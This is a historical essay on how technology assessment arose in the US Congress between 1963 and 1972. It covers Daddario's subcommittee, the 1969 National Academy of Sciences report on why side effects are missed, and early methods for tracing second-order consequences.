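# The origins of technology assessment in the United States, 1963–1972

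## How Congress came to ask for early warning about technology, 1963–1967

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's effects on society, with attention to indirect, delayed and unintended ones. It is meant to inform decisions such as whether to fund a technology, how to regulate it, or whether to look for another way of doing the same job. The idea took shape in the United States Congress in the 1960s, largely through a House subcommittee led by Emilio Daddario, a Democrat from Connecticut.

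Much of the interest is in second-order consequences, which are caused by a technology's direct effects. For example, a pesticide's direct effect is to kill the insects that eat a crop, and a second-order consequence is a decline in the birds that fed on those insects. Third-order consequences follow from second-order ones, and so on.

Hahn and Chalk (1972), in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, wrote up the legislative history for members of Congress two months after it ended. Its main dates, with a few from other records, are these:

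- **August 1963:** The House Committee on Science and Astronautics sets up a Subcommittee on Science, Research, and Development, with Daddario in the chair. Hearings begin in October.
- **17 October 1966:** The subcommittee publishes a progress report that calls for "early warning" of technology's effects.
- **7 March 1967:** Daddario introduces a bill for a Technology Assessment Board. A seminar follows in September.
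- **July 1969:** The National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering publish studies that the subcommittee had requested.
- **April 1970:** Daddario brings a bill for an Office of Technology Assessment to the House floor.
- **October 1972:** Congress passes the Technology Assessment Act and President Nixon signs it.

Two problems lay behind these events. Congress had no technical advice independent of the executive branch, and nobody had the job of foreseeing the side effects of technologies. Daddario's subcommittee took up the two problems together, though they call for rather different remedies. Congress could get advice from experts who would answer its questions, but to learn of unforeseen effects it needed someone to tell it things it had not thought to ask about.

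### Advice independent of the executive branch

Rising spending on research made Congress's lack of scientific advice pressing. In *How Congress Deals with Science and Technology*, a 1964 talk to a conference on space, Daddario said that the whole country had spent about $300 million a year on research and development before the Second World War. The government alone was now asking Congress for $15.3 billion. To manage such sums, the White House had acquired a science adviser, an advisory committee of scientists, a council to coordinate the departments and an Office of Science and Technology. Daddario listed these with some admiration in *Science and Public Policy*, a talk he gave that October, and added that virtually all the older departments had science advisers too.

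Congress had nothing comparable when it voted the money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, quotes George Miller, the chairman of the full committee, complaining in 1963 that members "have to take a great deal on faith". His Republican colleague James Fulton agreed. Congress relied for information on the Bureau of the Budget, which was part of the executive branch and, in Fulton's view, offered no scientific judgment on the relative worth of programs. Members also felt their own lack of scientific training. Charles Mosher, the subcommittee's senior Republican, remarked in 1966 that most committees, unlike his, handled "subjects on which the whole human race has had some experience". He had found it a revelation to watch his committee's one member with a science doctorate question expert witnesses.

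Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska told the Senate that when a committee wanted an expert opinion on a program, it often had to ask the scientists who had thought the program up and "who will spend the money" if Congress approved it. On 13 August 1963 he introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Science and Technology, which went to committee and never reached the floor. He continued to press the issue that December, telling a House subcommittee that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that by law belonged to Congress.

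Daddario's hearings had opened by then. The first witness was Frederick Seitz, president of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of eminent scientists that Congress had chartered in 1863 to advise the government. Daddario told him that the Academy had always been close to the executive branch but never to Congress. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, conceded that government science had "exceeded the congressional ability to deal with what the executive is doing". Because Wiesner stood to gain most from this imbalance, his admission is better evidence of it than congressmen's complaints.

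The remedies of the next year were modest. In December 1963 Miller's committee made a formal agreement with the National Academy of Sciences for studies of science policy, according to Miller's preface to the Academy's *Technology* (1969). Daddario called the resulting contract the first of its kind in the Academy's 101 years. A 1964 staff study, *Scientific and Technical Advice for the Congress*, found no agreement on what sort of advisory body Congress should have and recommended no new agency. It favored using the two Academies more and adding technically trained people to committee staffs and to the Legislative Reference Service, the Library of Congress's research service for Congress. Daddario had been leaning the same way, believing that the standing committees could do the work if they had stronger staffs and hired consultants for truly technical matters. By the autumn the Library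 had created a Science Policy Research Division inside the Legislative Reference Service.

All of this helped committees that already knew what to ask. Members could now find someone to tell them whether a reactor design was sound, but if they had not thought to ask where the waste would go, the strengthened library staff would not necessarily raise the issue.

### Side effects that nobody had the job of foreseeing

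The subcommittee had touched on side effects in its first publication, a statement of purpose from 1963. Daddario wrote there that Congress faced the "social, political, and economic side effects" of a technological revolution. He relayed the fear that the revolution might outrun both the supply of talented people and the time needed to direct it wisely. Kunkle concludes that Daddario wanted from the start to moderate or steer technology. He may have, but the subcommittee's announced objectives suggest that it took up that aim more gradually. *Physics Today* listed four of them in January 1965, none of which mentioned side effects: to evaluate research across the country, to strengthen Congress's sources of advice, to turn scientific resources to national goals, and to oversee the National Science Foundation, the agency that funds basic research.

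Daddario was concerned about them nonetheless. In his October 1964 talk he worried that technology, while raising the standard of living, produced "conditions of concentrated living" that left people less free than their ancestors. He said pollution needed to be treated as a single system in which air, water and soil affect one another, and that a pilot study of this kind had only just begun. He expected the by-products of fossil fuels to become intolerable, and he wanted to know where to draw the line on letting machines make decisions.

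Public concern about the harms of technology was also growing. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* cites Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), on cars, as background to Daddario's work. President Kennedy told the National Academy of Sciences in 1963 that science modifies the natural environment as it investigates it, and that government had to weigh large experiments against the harm they might do. Richard Carpenter of the Legislative Reference Service recalled the speech in a seminar paper that Kasper (1969) edited for publication in *Technology Assessment*. Carpenter's "harbingers" of technology assessment included nuclear weapon tests, persistent pesticides, smog, detergents that do not break down, automation, and thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects.

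Clarence Danhof, an analyst at George Washington University, explained in the same volume why such effects came to light so late, without assuming that anyone had acted in bad faith. A developer tests a new product against the criteria it considers relevant, finds no serious fault and puts it on sale. The public then uses the product under conditions that the tests did not cover. Harm shows up among scattered users, sometimes years later, and somebody has to trace it back to its cause. Investigators did this quickly for thalidomide and very slowly for cigarettes and emphysema. A few fields had official checkpoints, notably new drugs, which needed the approval of the Food and Drug Administration. Elsewhere a product could go from the laboratory to mass use without anyone having a duty to ask how it would affect people who never bought it.

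### The 1966 report and the origin of the term

Hahn and Chalk date the committee's serious work on the subject from 1965. That work led to the progress report of 17 October 1966, in which the subcommittee rejected the old assumption that there would be "ample time to iron out any bugs on a leisurely shakedown cruise". The dangers it named included toxic pesticides, pollution, radioactive waste and the exhaustion of resources, as well as technological unemployment and the invasion of personal liberty by electronic snooping and computer data banks. The subcommittee concluded that, since Congress could not count on foreseeing such dangers, it would benefit greatly from an "early warning" system for technology's good results as well as its bad ones.

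The subcommittee's report was also the first to use the term "technology assessment", according to Hahn and Chalk. They were well placed to know, since they wrote only six years later, inside the research service that had worked with the subcommittee. They credit the thinking behind the report to the committee's members and staff together, without singling out an author. Philip Yeager, whose name comes up in connection with the term, was a counsel to the full committee. He is listed under that title at the front of the 1969 National Academy of Sciences volume, and Kasper records him among the participants in that year's George Washington University seminars on technology assessment. His work would have put him close to the drafting of the subcommittee's papers, but that is weak evidence for crediting him with the phrase. It is safer to attribute it to the subcommittee's report.

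### The bill, the statement and the seminar of 1967

On 7 March 1967 Daddario introduced H.R. 6698, a bill to create a Technology Assessment Board. According to Hahn and Chalk, he meant the bill to focus and stimulate discussion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reprints the bill's statement of purpose, under which the Board would identify the potential of applied research and promote its transfer into practical use. The Board would also identify undesirable by-products and side effects "in advance of their crystallization" and inform the public, so that somebody could eliminate or reduce them.

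In the bill, the promotion of useful technology comes before the warning against harm. Kellman (1974), in *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers*, points out that the Board would have supplied information to the executive branch as well as to Congress. Congress would therefore have shared its adviser with the White House, which was hardly what Miller and Bartlett had been asking for in 1963. In this first version, which failed, Daddario focused much more on side effects than on the balance between the branches.

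That summer Daddario explained his idea at greater length in *Technology assessment* (1967), a nineteen-page statement. He described assessment as a form of policy research that identifies desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences and gives the policymaker a balanced appraisal. An uncertain consequence is one that the analyst can foresee without knowing how severe it will be. Daddario recommended further research, experiments and pilot projects to deal with these before the technology spread.

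Daddario sketched a method in which the analyst starts with a project or a government action and traces its consequences. The direct effects are easy to spot. They in turn cause second-order effects, which Daddario called indirect or derivative. The further the analyst looks into the future, the more causes each derivative effect has, and the harder it is to attribute to one technology.

Daddario concluded from this that assessment should in principle identify every impact, but emphasize short-term ones that the natural sciences could measure and consequences that analysts could predict "with a useful degree of probability". He considered changes in values and attitudes important but mostly outside its focus, so analysts would judge impacts by present values. His caution is understandable, since he was trying to persuade Congress to accept a new kind of study. But it is hard to reconcile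 with the report of the previous October, because natural scientists can measure smog but would have difficulty measuring the loss of personal liberty to a data bank.

He was clear, at least, that assessment was "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment". It might draw on forecasting and planning, but only to set out the consequences of each course of action. According to Hahn and Chalk, he argued that there were dangers both in acting and in not acting. Assessment could stifle an advance, but technologists often failed to see the risks of their own inventions and were too confident that they could fix any defects later. Some major effects, he said, were irreversible and would take the choice away from later generations.

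The subcommittee planned to explore the subject through hearings, seminars, studies by the two Academies, and work by the Legislative Reference Service. It held a technology assessment seminar on 21 and 22 September 1967, and the House Science and Astronautics Committee published the proceedings as *Technology assessment seminar* (1968). The request to the National Academy of Sciences led to its 1969 report.

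### What early warning involves

Someone watching technology has to decide what counts as a signal, whereas a radar operator already knows what an aircraft looks like. In that respect, the comparison with radar suggested by the military-sounding phrase "early warning" is misleading.

For Daddario, a signal was a likely consequence that was not yet fixed. It could be a benefit that people were about to miss. It did not have to be certain, since he had a separate class for uncertain consequences, but it needed a plausible chain of cause and effect. Suppose a chemist finds that a new pesticide stays in the soil for years, but nobody has been hurt. The finding is a signal because the pesticide could plausibly pass from the soil into streams and then into fish.

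Early warning requires someone to look for harmful side effects. A pesticide manufacturer has reason to test whether its product kills insects and is safe to handle, but less reason to study its effects on fish. Bartlett's complaint about expert witnesses applies here too, because a product's sponsor is a poor choice to look for its harms. The 1967 bill would have given that job to a standing Board. But in his statement that summer, Daddario allowed that anyone could prepare an assessment, though it would be more useful if a particular group of policymakers had first outlined the problem for the analysts.

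The warning also has to reach people who can use it. In the 1966 report, the warning was meant for Congress, and the 1967 bill added the executive branch and the public. In the pesticide case, these would be the committee that writes pesticide law, the department that administers it, and the people who live downstream.

Finally, a warning must come while the decision is still open, which is the point of the 1967 bill's odd phrase about crystallization. Before farmers depend on the pesticide and factories exist to make it, Congress can restrict it, fund research into a substitute, or allow a trial in one region. Ten years later, Congress formally has the same choices, but each is far harder to carry out. However, the earlier anyone assesses a technology, the less evidence there is about its effects. Daddario's pilot projects were a way to manage this difficulty, since they produce evidence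 while the commitment is still small.

Early warning differs from answering questions for Congress, even if the same people do both. A committee usually asks a question because it already has a bill, a budget request or a scandal in front of it. Early warning starts with the analyst, who may have to raise an unwelcome subject with members who have shown no interest in it. A service that only answers questions can be prompt, expert and entirely independent of the White House, and still miss a hazard such as a pesticide because nobody asked about it. Daddario's idea already leaned somewhat towards answering questions, because he wanted policymakers to outline the problem beforehand. Kunkle judges that the office Congress eventually created also ended up closer to that kind of service.

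### Better use of technology

When Daddario presented his bill for an Office of Technology Assessment to the House in April 1970, he defined technology assessment more broadly, as "the evaluation of the impact of existing, new and developing technologies upon society". It was to give Congress better means of anticipating the possible effects of technology, "good and bad", in both the short and the long range. The new definition dropped the 1967 emphasis on the short term and explicitly included technologies already in use, although it was too late for early warning about many of them.

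Daddario was not an opponent of technology. He told the House that nearly every major ill could be traced to it in some way, but that the solution to every one lay at least partly in "better managed and better used technology". Kunkle thinks he was more drawn to technical fixes than to holding technology back, and his earlier record supports this. In the October 1964 talk in which he worried about pollution and lost freedom, he also complained that the country spent $5 billion on building highways and less than $30 million a year on research into building them better. He wanted more work on nuclear power and fuel cells. A congressional aide at one of the 1969 seminars in Kasper's volume noticed that Daddario always said "benefit" before he mentioned hazards. Carpenter argued at the same seminars that a restriction based on a false alarm can hurt society as much as an undesirable consequence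 can, and that a good assessment might give government the confidence to go ahead.

Still, Daddario did not promise that every assessment would end in approval. In the same speech of April 1970, he said that Congress had to understand technology, and that this meant learning "how and when to apply it; how and when not to apply it".

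## The 1969 Academy report: why effects are missed and who should look for them

In July 1969 the National Academy of Sciences delivered the report that Daddario had requested, *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice*. It was the third study under the Academy's agreement with Miller's committee, after one on basic research and one on applied science. Daddario already believed that Congress needed early warning. The report addressed the practical question of how the country could start to change the way it evaluated technologies without giving up the benefits of technical progress.

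### The panel and its abandoned case studies

Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, chaired the seventeen-member panel, and Laurence Tribe, a Harvard lawyer, was its executive director. The members included Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, who studied how organizations make decisions; the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg; and Louis Mayo, a dean at George Washington University, where the seminars that Kasper edited took place. Only Edward Creutz of the nuclear firm Gulf General Atomic and Morris Tanenbaum of Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, worked for industrial companies. No member came from a labor union or a consumer group, although the panel went on to complain about unrepresented interests.

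According to Brooks's covering letter, many members began as skeptics who thought the subject impossibly broad. They planned to learn from past attempts at assessment and past failures to foresee a technology's effects. But technologies and their effects varied so much that no reasonable number of cases could be representative. The members had already gathered much material, which they used as background but left out of the National Academy of Sciences report. One of the papers, cited in the report's notes, was Mayo's history of the national highway program and the trucking industry. In another, Creutz asked whether anyone could anticipate the effects of trace elements that contaminate the environment.

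The decision is defensible, but it left readers with only scattered examples for testing the panel's account of why people miss effects. Even a dozen unrepresentative cases would have given some idea of whether ignorance or indifference was more often to blame.

### Why people miss effects

Brooks wrote in the same letter that technology assessment was "already ubiquitous". Any company that launches a product, and any agency that funds a project, makes some estimate of the consequences, but only for itself. Brooks (1970), in *The Assessment of Technology*, a summary of the panel's work for *Scientific American*, explained that decision-makers often have "little incentive, responsibility or authority" to consider harm to anyone else. For the same reasons, he added, they may pass up technologies that would benefit other people.

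*Approaches and Recommendations*, the chapter on remedies in the National Academy of Sciences' report, gives examples of studies that federal agencies might fund. The Federal Aviation Agency, which was responsible for getting a supersonic airliner built, might pay for a study of the sonic boom. The Defense Department might pay for one on the ecological effects of its defoliants, and the Agriculture Department for one on how fertilizers pollute lakes. The panel did not want to stop agencies from funding such work, but it objected that money for large assessments came only from a technology's proponents or from crusaders for one part of the environment.

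The panel sorted the obstacles to better assessment into conceptual and institutional ones. The conceptual obstacles, which limit what even a disinterested analyst can foresee, are poor methods of analysis, failures of imagination, gaps in basic understanding and missing data. Creutz's subject, trace elements, could involve all four. If a factory releases tiny amounts of a metal, people may not think to ask about such a small quantity. If somebody does ask, there may be no record of how much of it was in the soil beforehand, and biologists may not know what small doses do over many years. Even with a good estimate of the harm, the analyst needs a way to weigh a slight risk to many people against the value of what the factory makes.

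Failures of imagination are probably the hardest of these to correct, since more money and better instruments do not obviously help. The panel cited a 1968 federal study of how traffic accidents had affected the legal system. An engineer assessing an early car might well have foreseen collisions, but would have been unlikely to foresee that they would crowd the courts.

Institutional obstacles arise where somebody could foresee an effect, or already knows about it, but has no reason or no power to act. The panel thought these did more damage than the conceptual ones. They include externalities, costs that fall on people other than the decision-maker. In an appendix to the National Academy of Sciences report, the panel described a town that discharges untreated sewage into a river that another town downstream uses for its water. It suggested merging the sewage authority with the water authority,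 so that the people who save money on treatment also have to deal with the dirty water.

Competition can produce the same result even when a company would like to behave better. The panel gave the example of the car industry, where any one manufacturer might feel unable to justify the cost of developing a much cleaner engine. If the government set a standard for every manufacturer, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for meeting it. The panel wanted the government to set only the standard and leave the design to engineers, who might find several good solutions without replacing the internal combustion engine with steam or electricity.

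Limits on an agency's jurisdiction can keep it from considering a technology's effects, as in a January 1969 case that the panel cited, *State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission*. Ten New England utilities had formed a company to build a nuclear reactor at Vernon, Vermont, on the Connecticut River, which borders New Hampshire. New Hampshire was worried about thermal pollution, the damage a plant does by returning warm cooling water to a river. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, refused to consider evidence about thermal pollution because it regarded heat as outside its jurisdiction. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld the refusal.

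According to Sports Illustrated's *The Nukes Are in Hot Water* (1969), the water pollution agency could not try to act until the plant had been built, damage had followed and people had protested. The article also described a remedy, a closed cooling circuit that worked rather like a car radiator. Better forecasting would have added very little here, because officials knew about the hazard and engineers knew how to avoid it. No agency had both the duty to consider the heat and the power to act before construction.

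Finally, some of the people whom a technology affects are too few, too poor or too scattered to make themselves heard. They can sometimes sue. The panel mentioned the litigation over the Santa Barbara oil spill, in which California was demanding $1.06 billion from the federal government and four oil companies. But lawsuits mostly come after the damage, and they help little when the harm is slight for each victim or hard to trace to its source, as it is with many second-order consequences.

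### Open options and the burden of uncertainty

The panel complained that existing assessments gave too little weight to keeping future options open. A city can change its bus routes next year, but it is more or less stuck with a highway built through a neighborhood. If the two plans look equally good today, the buses have an advantage that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison may leave out. Daddario had made a similar point about irreversible effects in 1967. The panel built it into its proposed system of priorities, which would treat an issue as urgent if delay might lead to irreversible consequences or if a large commitment of resources was imminent.

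When a technology's effects are uncertain, someone must bear the risk of a mistake. The public bears it if a developer may go ahead until somebody proves harm. If the developer has to prove safety first, the risk falls on the developer and on everyone who would have benefited from the product. The panel wanted society to deal "more rationally" with this burden, and its recommendations would have shifted part of it to the government. The government would pay for basic research before and during a technology's development, and for monitoring to detect low-level effects soon after its introduction. It might also take on some of an investor's initial risk, as it had with atomic energy, and later recover the expense through a tax on the industry or a charge to users.

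Such research is a sensible way to reduce uncertainty, but it takes time, and someone has to decide what happens in the meantime. The panel would not let its new assessment body make that decision.

### A body that may study and recommend but not act

The panel set three principles for any new body: pluralism, neutrality and caution. For pluralism it relied on Simon, who had told a Senate subcommittee that March that technological decisions are made by "millions of people at millions of moments". Knowledge held only within a Department of Technology Assessment would not reach them. One organization also could not employ experts on everything, or stay open-minded without outside critics. The panel therefore envisaged a network of assessors across government, universities and industry. The new body would not take over existing assessments, but would try to improve their ground rules. It would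 also need the cooperation of business, which it would not get if it treated companies as suspects.

To keep the body neutral, the panel wanted it to have no role in promoting or controlling any technology. It was to "study and to recommend but not to act". It would not be responsible for getting a supersonic airliner built, as the Federal Aviation Agency was, or for protecting the public from dangerous drugs, as the Food and Drug Administration was. Above all, it would have no authority to approve or "clear" new technologies.

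The panel opposed creating an agency that could forbid technologies, partly because it expected such an agency to attract political pressure it could not resist, become corrupt and collapse. But the panel would have opposed the agency even if it stayed honest, because choosing between technologies means choosing between people's interests. The panel believed that in a representative government, politicians and regulators with narrow, specific mandates should make those choices.

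No formula can take the politics out of these choices. In a note, the panel cited Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under certain natural conditions, no method can turn individual preferences into a social choice. Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three towns in a valley are considering a highway, a railway or no construction:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
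| Town A | Highway | Railway | Nothing |
| Town B | Railway | Nothing | Highway |
| Town C | Nothing | Highway | Railway |

Of the three towns in the valley, two prefer the highway to the railway, two prefer the railway to building nothing, and two prefer building nothing to the highway. Whichever option an assessor recommended as the valley's choice, two of the towns would prefer another. The assessor can tell the towns what each plan would do, but cannot calculate which one they want as a group.

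The panel admitted that keeping the body neutral conflicted with making it influential, and called the combination "something of a paradox". It did not want to add "one more voice" to those already calling for change, so it wanted the body to be close to those in power. One part would work closely with the President "in his political capacity" and another with Congress. The congressional part might have the power to subpoena information from any agency, and the Bureau of the Budget would not screen the body's communications to check that they conformed to the administration's program.

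The panel proposed to let in as many competing influences as possible instead of trying to keep influence out. The new body would alert groups that a decision might affect and give them a hearing if they insisted. Ombudsmen would speak for interests too weak to represent themselves. Early discussions would stay private so that experts could speculate freely, and the public would review the results. The scheme is rather hopeful, because pressures balance only if they are roughly equal, and the panel itself had concluded that they are not. Much would depend on the ombudsmen, whom somebody in government would have to appoint and pay.

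### How an assessment can do harm

The panel illustrated what could go wrong with an example from discussions about the future of audio-visual teaching. A city can broadcast televised lessons from a central source to all its schools, or it can stock school libraries with film or videotape cartridges for teachers to choose from and use when they like. Broadcasting may be cheaper and may spread the best material more widely, but it ties teachers to a schedule and to someone else's choice of lesson.

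Suppose an assessor reports all this accurately and lists the teachers' freedom as a benefit of cartridges. If the city's school administrators trust their own consultants more than they trust teachers, they may see that freedom as a threat to central control, and the assessor has alerted them to it before any school has bought a cartridge. The administrators are organized and influential, while the teachers who would gain are not, so when the administrators oppose the cartridges, they win. Without the assessment, they might not have noticed the threat until teachers were already used to choosing their own films.

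Nothing in the assessment was false, and the technology would have harmed nobody, except that some officials would have lost control. Daddario had hoped that assessment would identify benefits as well as dangers, but in this example identifying a benefit did harm, because it gave early warning to people with a reason to stop a useful change. The panel concluded that better assessment had to come with better representation for weak and poorly organized groups. The example is hypothetical, but the panel said that firms in construction and transportation had already misused findings of danger to suppress competing technologies.

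The panel also warned that because assessors cannot study everything, the technologies they examine may end up bearing more of their social and environmental costs than equally harmful ones that escape attention. Investors would then favor the unexamined technologies for no good reason. The panel added that an assessment can make a predetermined conclusion look objective, as systems analysis sometimes had.

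It is usually easier to foresee a problem than the invention that will solve it. The panel cited the economist Albert Hirschman's essay on the "hiding hand", his term for how people take on worthwhile projects because they underestimate the difficulties, and then prove more inventive than they expected. An assessor who listed every difficulty at the start might have talked them out of these projects. The panel wanted a balance between faith in such inventiveness and rational analysis, but gave no rule for finding one.

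The panel split over the last hazard, that assessment would discourage innovation in general. Most members accepted that assessment would impose some costs and might worry innovators. But they thought that companies could usually recover the costs through higher prices, and that society would avoid larger costs later. They very much doubted that total innovation would fall, and they expected its quality to improve.

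Tanenbaum did not fully agree, and the panel printed his separate statement as an appendix. He spent his career in the Bell System and, according to the Science History Institute, later took charge of all development at Bell Labs, so he had a closer view of industrial research than most of his colleagues. The majority's reasoning has a gap, because a company can recover an expense through prices only once it has something to sell. If it cannot predict how the assessors will view a product, it may never start work on it. The majority gave no figures on how often that would happen.

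### What the body would do and where it would sit

The panel proposed to begin with technologies that the federal government sponsored or strongly affected, such as highways, airports, nuclear power and weather modification. It saw little hope of improving how others handled technology if the government could not improve its own practices.

It divided the work in the executive branch between two existing organizations. A new division of the National Science Foundation would:

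- commission studies of particular technologies from outside organizations;
- give grants for research that scholars proposed themselves;
- review the assessments of other agencies;
- examine permanent systems of assessment, such as the Food and Drug Administration's.

The President's Office of Science and Technology would run an information center, publish an annual report that set priorities, hold conferences and write policy papers with specific recommendations. The panel thought the whole operation might eventually have a budget of about $50 million, with roughly 80 percent for contracts and grants.

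The panel called grants indispensable to an "early warning" function. Under a contract, the government defines the problem, but with a grant, a biologist worried about something no official has heard of can propose to study it. The panel remarked that even a proposal too weak to fund might alert the government to a new danger. It expected contracts to take most of the money at first and grants to overtake them later.

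The panel doubted that executive agencies would broaden their outlook without outside pressure, so it thought Congress needed its own body for assessing technology. The existing committees had too many rivalries and divided jurisdictions to apply that pressure coherently. The panel offered two designs. One was a joint committee of the House and Senate that would set its own agenda and have no power over particular bills or appropriations. The other was a Technology Assessment Office with about fifteen professional staff, which would take assignments from the Vice President, the Speaker and committee chairmen, but not from individual members. The President would appoint its director with the Senate's consent, and only a resolution of both houses could remove him.

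A joint committee would attract more attention and be readier to question the assumptions behind a policy, but its political ties could also compromise its integrity. An office could more easily serve the many committees interested in technology, but might be so colorless that nobody would listen to it in a controversy. The panel left the choice to Congress.

The panel also considered an independent board, like the regulatory commissions, but rejected it as too far from both political power and the public. It acknowledged that it had given little attention to military technology, which received more than half of the government's research spending. Proponents of new weapons controlled most of the information that a critic would need. When military technology was adapted for civilian use, as with nuclear reactors and jet aircraft, loose standards could carry over with it. The panel called this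 "almost the most glaring gap" in the country's arrangements, and suggested that people without responsibility for national security might assess classified projects.

The panel "agreed to disagree" about whether the President or Congress should have the larger share of the work. An executive agency would be more professional and have more credibility with scientists, but it would have to heed the President's program and might be slow to question its own assumptions. A congressional body would be better at educating the public and hearing from the people affected, but such bodies tended to be short of staff and to let individual legislators' requests determine their priorities. Brooks reported that members also doubted, to varying degrees, that the Office of Science and Technology and the National Science Foundation could do the job as they stood. The panel insisted only that both branches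 have some role, and that the role in Congress belong to a body outside the existing specialized committees.

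## How analysts proposed to trace second-order consequences

Social scientists had studied unintended effects long before Daddario's subcommittee took an interest in them. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published a short paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action," on why people fail to foresee the results of what they do. They may lack the knowledge, assume that what worked before will work again, or want the immediate result so badly that they ignore any others. Merton added that a public prediction can change the behavior it describes and so prove false.

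Merton explained why foresight fails but offered no procedure for improving it. Raymond Bauer and his colleagues tried to supply one in *Second-Order Consequences* (1969). According to the bibliography in Guy Black's *Technology Assessment—What Should It Be?* (1971), the book set out a framework for evaluating large-scale technologies and applied it to the space program. Others were soon also trying to trace the effects of a technology two or more steps away.

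### Choosing where to start

Harvey Brooks's panel blamed missed effects more on institutions than on ignorance. *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an appendix to the panel's 1969 report, discussed how to trace second-order consequences. An analyst could start from a technology, a part of society, the environment, the individual, or some mixture of these.

The panel defined a technology broadly enough to include its supporting system of laws, services and institutions. "The automobile" therefore also covered factories, dealers, service stations, the highway program, traffic police, liability insurance and accident law.

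Even with this broad definition, the starting point affects what an analyst is likely to find. For the car, the choices might work out like this:

| Starting point | What the analyst might study | What the analyst might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The car and its supporting system | Exhaust, accidents, roads, insurance | Effects that the car has only in combination with something else |
| Employment in a city | Why jobs have moved away from people who need them | New technologies that could help |
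| The air over a city | Every source of smog, including cars | Cleaner engines, or other ways to travel |
| A child living beside a highway | Lifetime exposure to lead, noise and accidents | How to weigh the child's risk against everyone else's benefit |

The panel quoted a Harvard study that illustrates the second row. Cars and better roads let businesses and families leave the old city centers. Poor and black residents often could not follow the jobs, partly because of the cost and partly because of restrictions on where black people could live, so unemployment persisted among them even when the economy was doing well. An analyst who started from the car would probably predict the suburbs. But housing discrimination, which is needed to explain much of this unemployment, is not an effect of the car. An analyst who started from the unemployment would have a better chance of finding both causes.

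The panel thought that starting an assessment from a technology worked especially poorly when several causes combine. For example, several towns and farms may each discharge a tolerable amount of waste into a lake, but once the total passes a threshold, the lake deteriorates rapidly. Analysts who assessed each source separately could conclude that none of them was a problem.

The panel also had doubts about the alternatives. "Environmental quality" covered everything from solid waste to mental health, which might be too much to organize a study around. Studies of the individual were hard to focus, though they could turn up new subjects, such as the effect of electronic data systems on privacy. The panel concluded that analysts needed elements of all four approaches. This is sensible advice, but it makes the work much larger, and the panel did not explain how to decide when to stop.

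The panel specified what makes an effect "derivative", or indirect. An effect might qualify if people could alter, reverse or avoid many of the links between it and the technology, or if it had several distinct causes. It might also come from options that the technology closes off, as when industrial waste makes a lake unfit for swimming. Some effects do not require people to use the technology. The panel suggested that the mere availability of nuclear power could change how the price of conventional power varies from place to place, and so affect where factories locate.

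### Why the effects of dispersed technologies come to light late

A nuclear reactor requires a large investment, usually of public money at first, and an explicit political decision to build it. That gives an assessor a date to work toward and gives the government what the panel called a "handle". Jet aircraft and communications satellites were similar.

Cars, televisions, transistors, computers and farm machinery spread through many small purchases and investments. No single buyer decides that a country will have a hundred million cars, and the effect of each car is too small to notice. The panel observed that significant effects of such technologies become visible only after the technologies are widely used, when restricting them is much harder.

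The panel qualified this in two ways. Work on organ transplants was scattered among many hospitals, yet it was so visible that public policy could influence it directly. Government also had more influence over dispersed technologies than people tended to think, since it built the highways and licensed the television stations. A decision to fund a highway program could therefore be an occasion to assess the car, even though nobody had ever made a decision about the car itself.

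### The National Academy of Engineering's three trials

Brooks's panel had abandoned its case studies. The engineers tried some assessments and published the results in the National Academy of Engineering's *Study of technology assessment* (1969), a volume of just over 200 pages that the House committee printed in July. According to Physics Today's *Government Interest in Technology Assessment Grows* (1970), the Academy's Committee on Public Engineering Policy, chaired by Chauncey Starr of the University of California, Los Angeles, conducted three "experiments in technology assessment". It set up three task forces to study:

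- the technology of teaching aids;
- the noise of subsonic aircraft;
- multiphasic health screening, which means giving people a whole battery of medical tests at once.

Aircraft noise, teaching aids and health screening were well-chosen subjects for a trial because they pose different problems. Aircraft noise was already a nuisance, so the analysts knew which effect they were studying and could concentrate on its causes and remedies. With teaching aids, they started from a set of devices and had to work out how these might affect education. Health screening has an obvious direct benefit, but false alarms could also send many healthy people to doctors.

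The study offered observations on method in each area and suggested how to do a more complete assessment. Black quoted its introduction to the work on teaching aids, which shows how the task force chose its scope. The task force considered a complete assessment, covering all educational institutions, too broad. Since most of its members came from higher education, it studied only colleges and universities. That scope would have excluded the dispute Brooks's panel had imagined between schoolteachers and their administrators over lesson films.

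Black took this as a sign of how hard it is to do assessments with people whose habits and ambitions are tied to established disciplines. The trials are reasonable evidence that a committee of experts can assess a subject it already understands, but weaker evidence that it can provide early warning, because the teaching-aids group left out the effects its members were least equipped to see.

### MITRE's seven steps

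In May 1970 the White House Office of Science and Technology and the MITRE Corporation, a research organization, began a joint project to develop a general method. O'Neill (1971), in *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, described the project and carried out its trial study of computer networks. Martin Jones, who coordinated the research, wrote the volume on method. Its seven steps, as reproduced in Don Craig's thesis *Technology Assessment* (1973), were in outline:

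1. **Define the task.** Decide how broad and deep the study will be.
2. **Describe the technologies.** Include those that support the main technology and those that compete with it.
3. **State assumptions about society.** Identify the nontechnical factors that will influence how people apply the technology.
4. **Identify areas of impact.** Work out which features of society the technology will influence most.
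5. **Make a preliminary analysis.** Trace how the technology produces its effects.
6. **Identify possible actions.** Develop programs that would get the most public benefit from the technology.
7. **Complete the analysis.** Estimate how far each action would change the effects found in the fifth step.

The order is useful because the fifth step gives a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes. In the seventh, the analyst reassesses the same effects for each possible action. A legislator can then compare, say, the effects of computer networks with and without a privacy law.

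O'Neill's study followed this scheme for the years up to 1985. It listed seventy projected impacts and examined privacy as its main example. O'Neill expected "a serious level of abuse" of citizens' rights unless there were adequate safeguards, and he recommended looking for both technical and legal solutions. Daddario's subcommittee had named computer data banks as a danger in 1966, but O'Neill also suggested responses, including monitoring, research and legislation.

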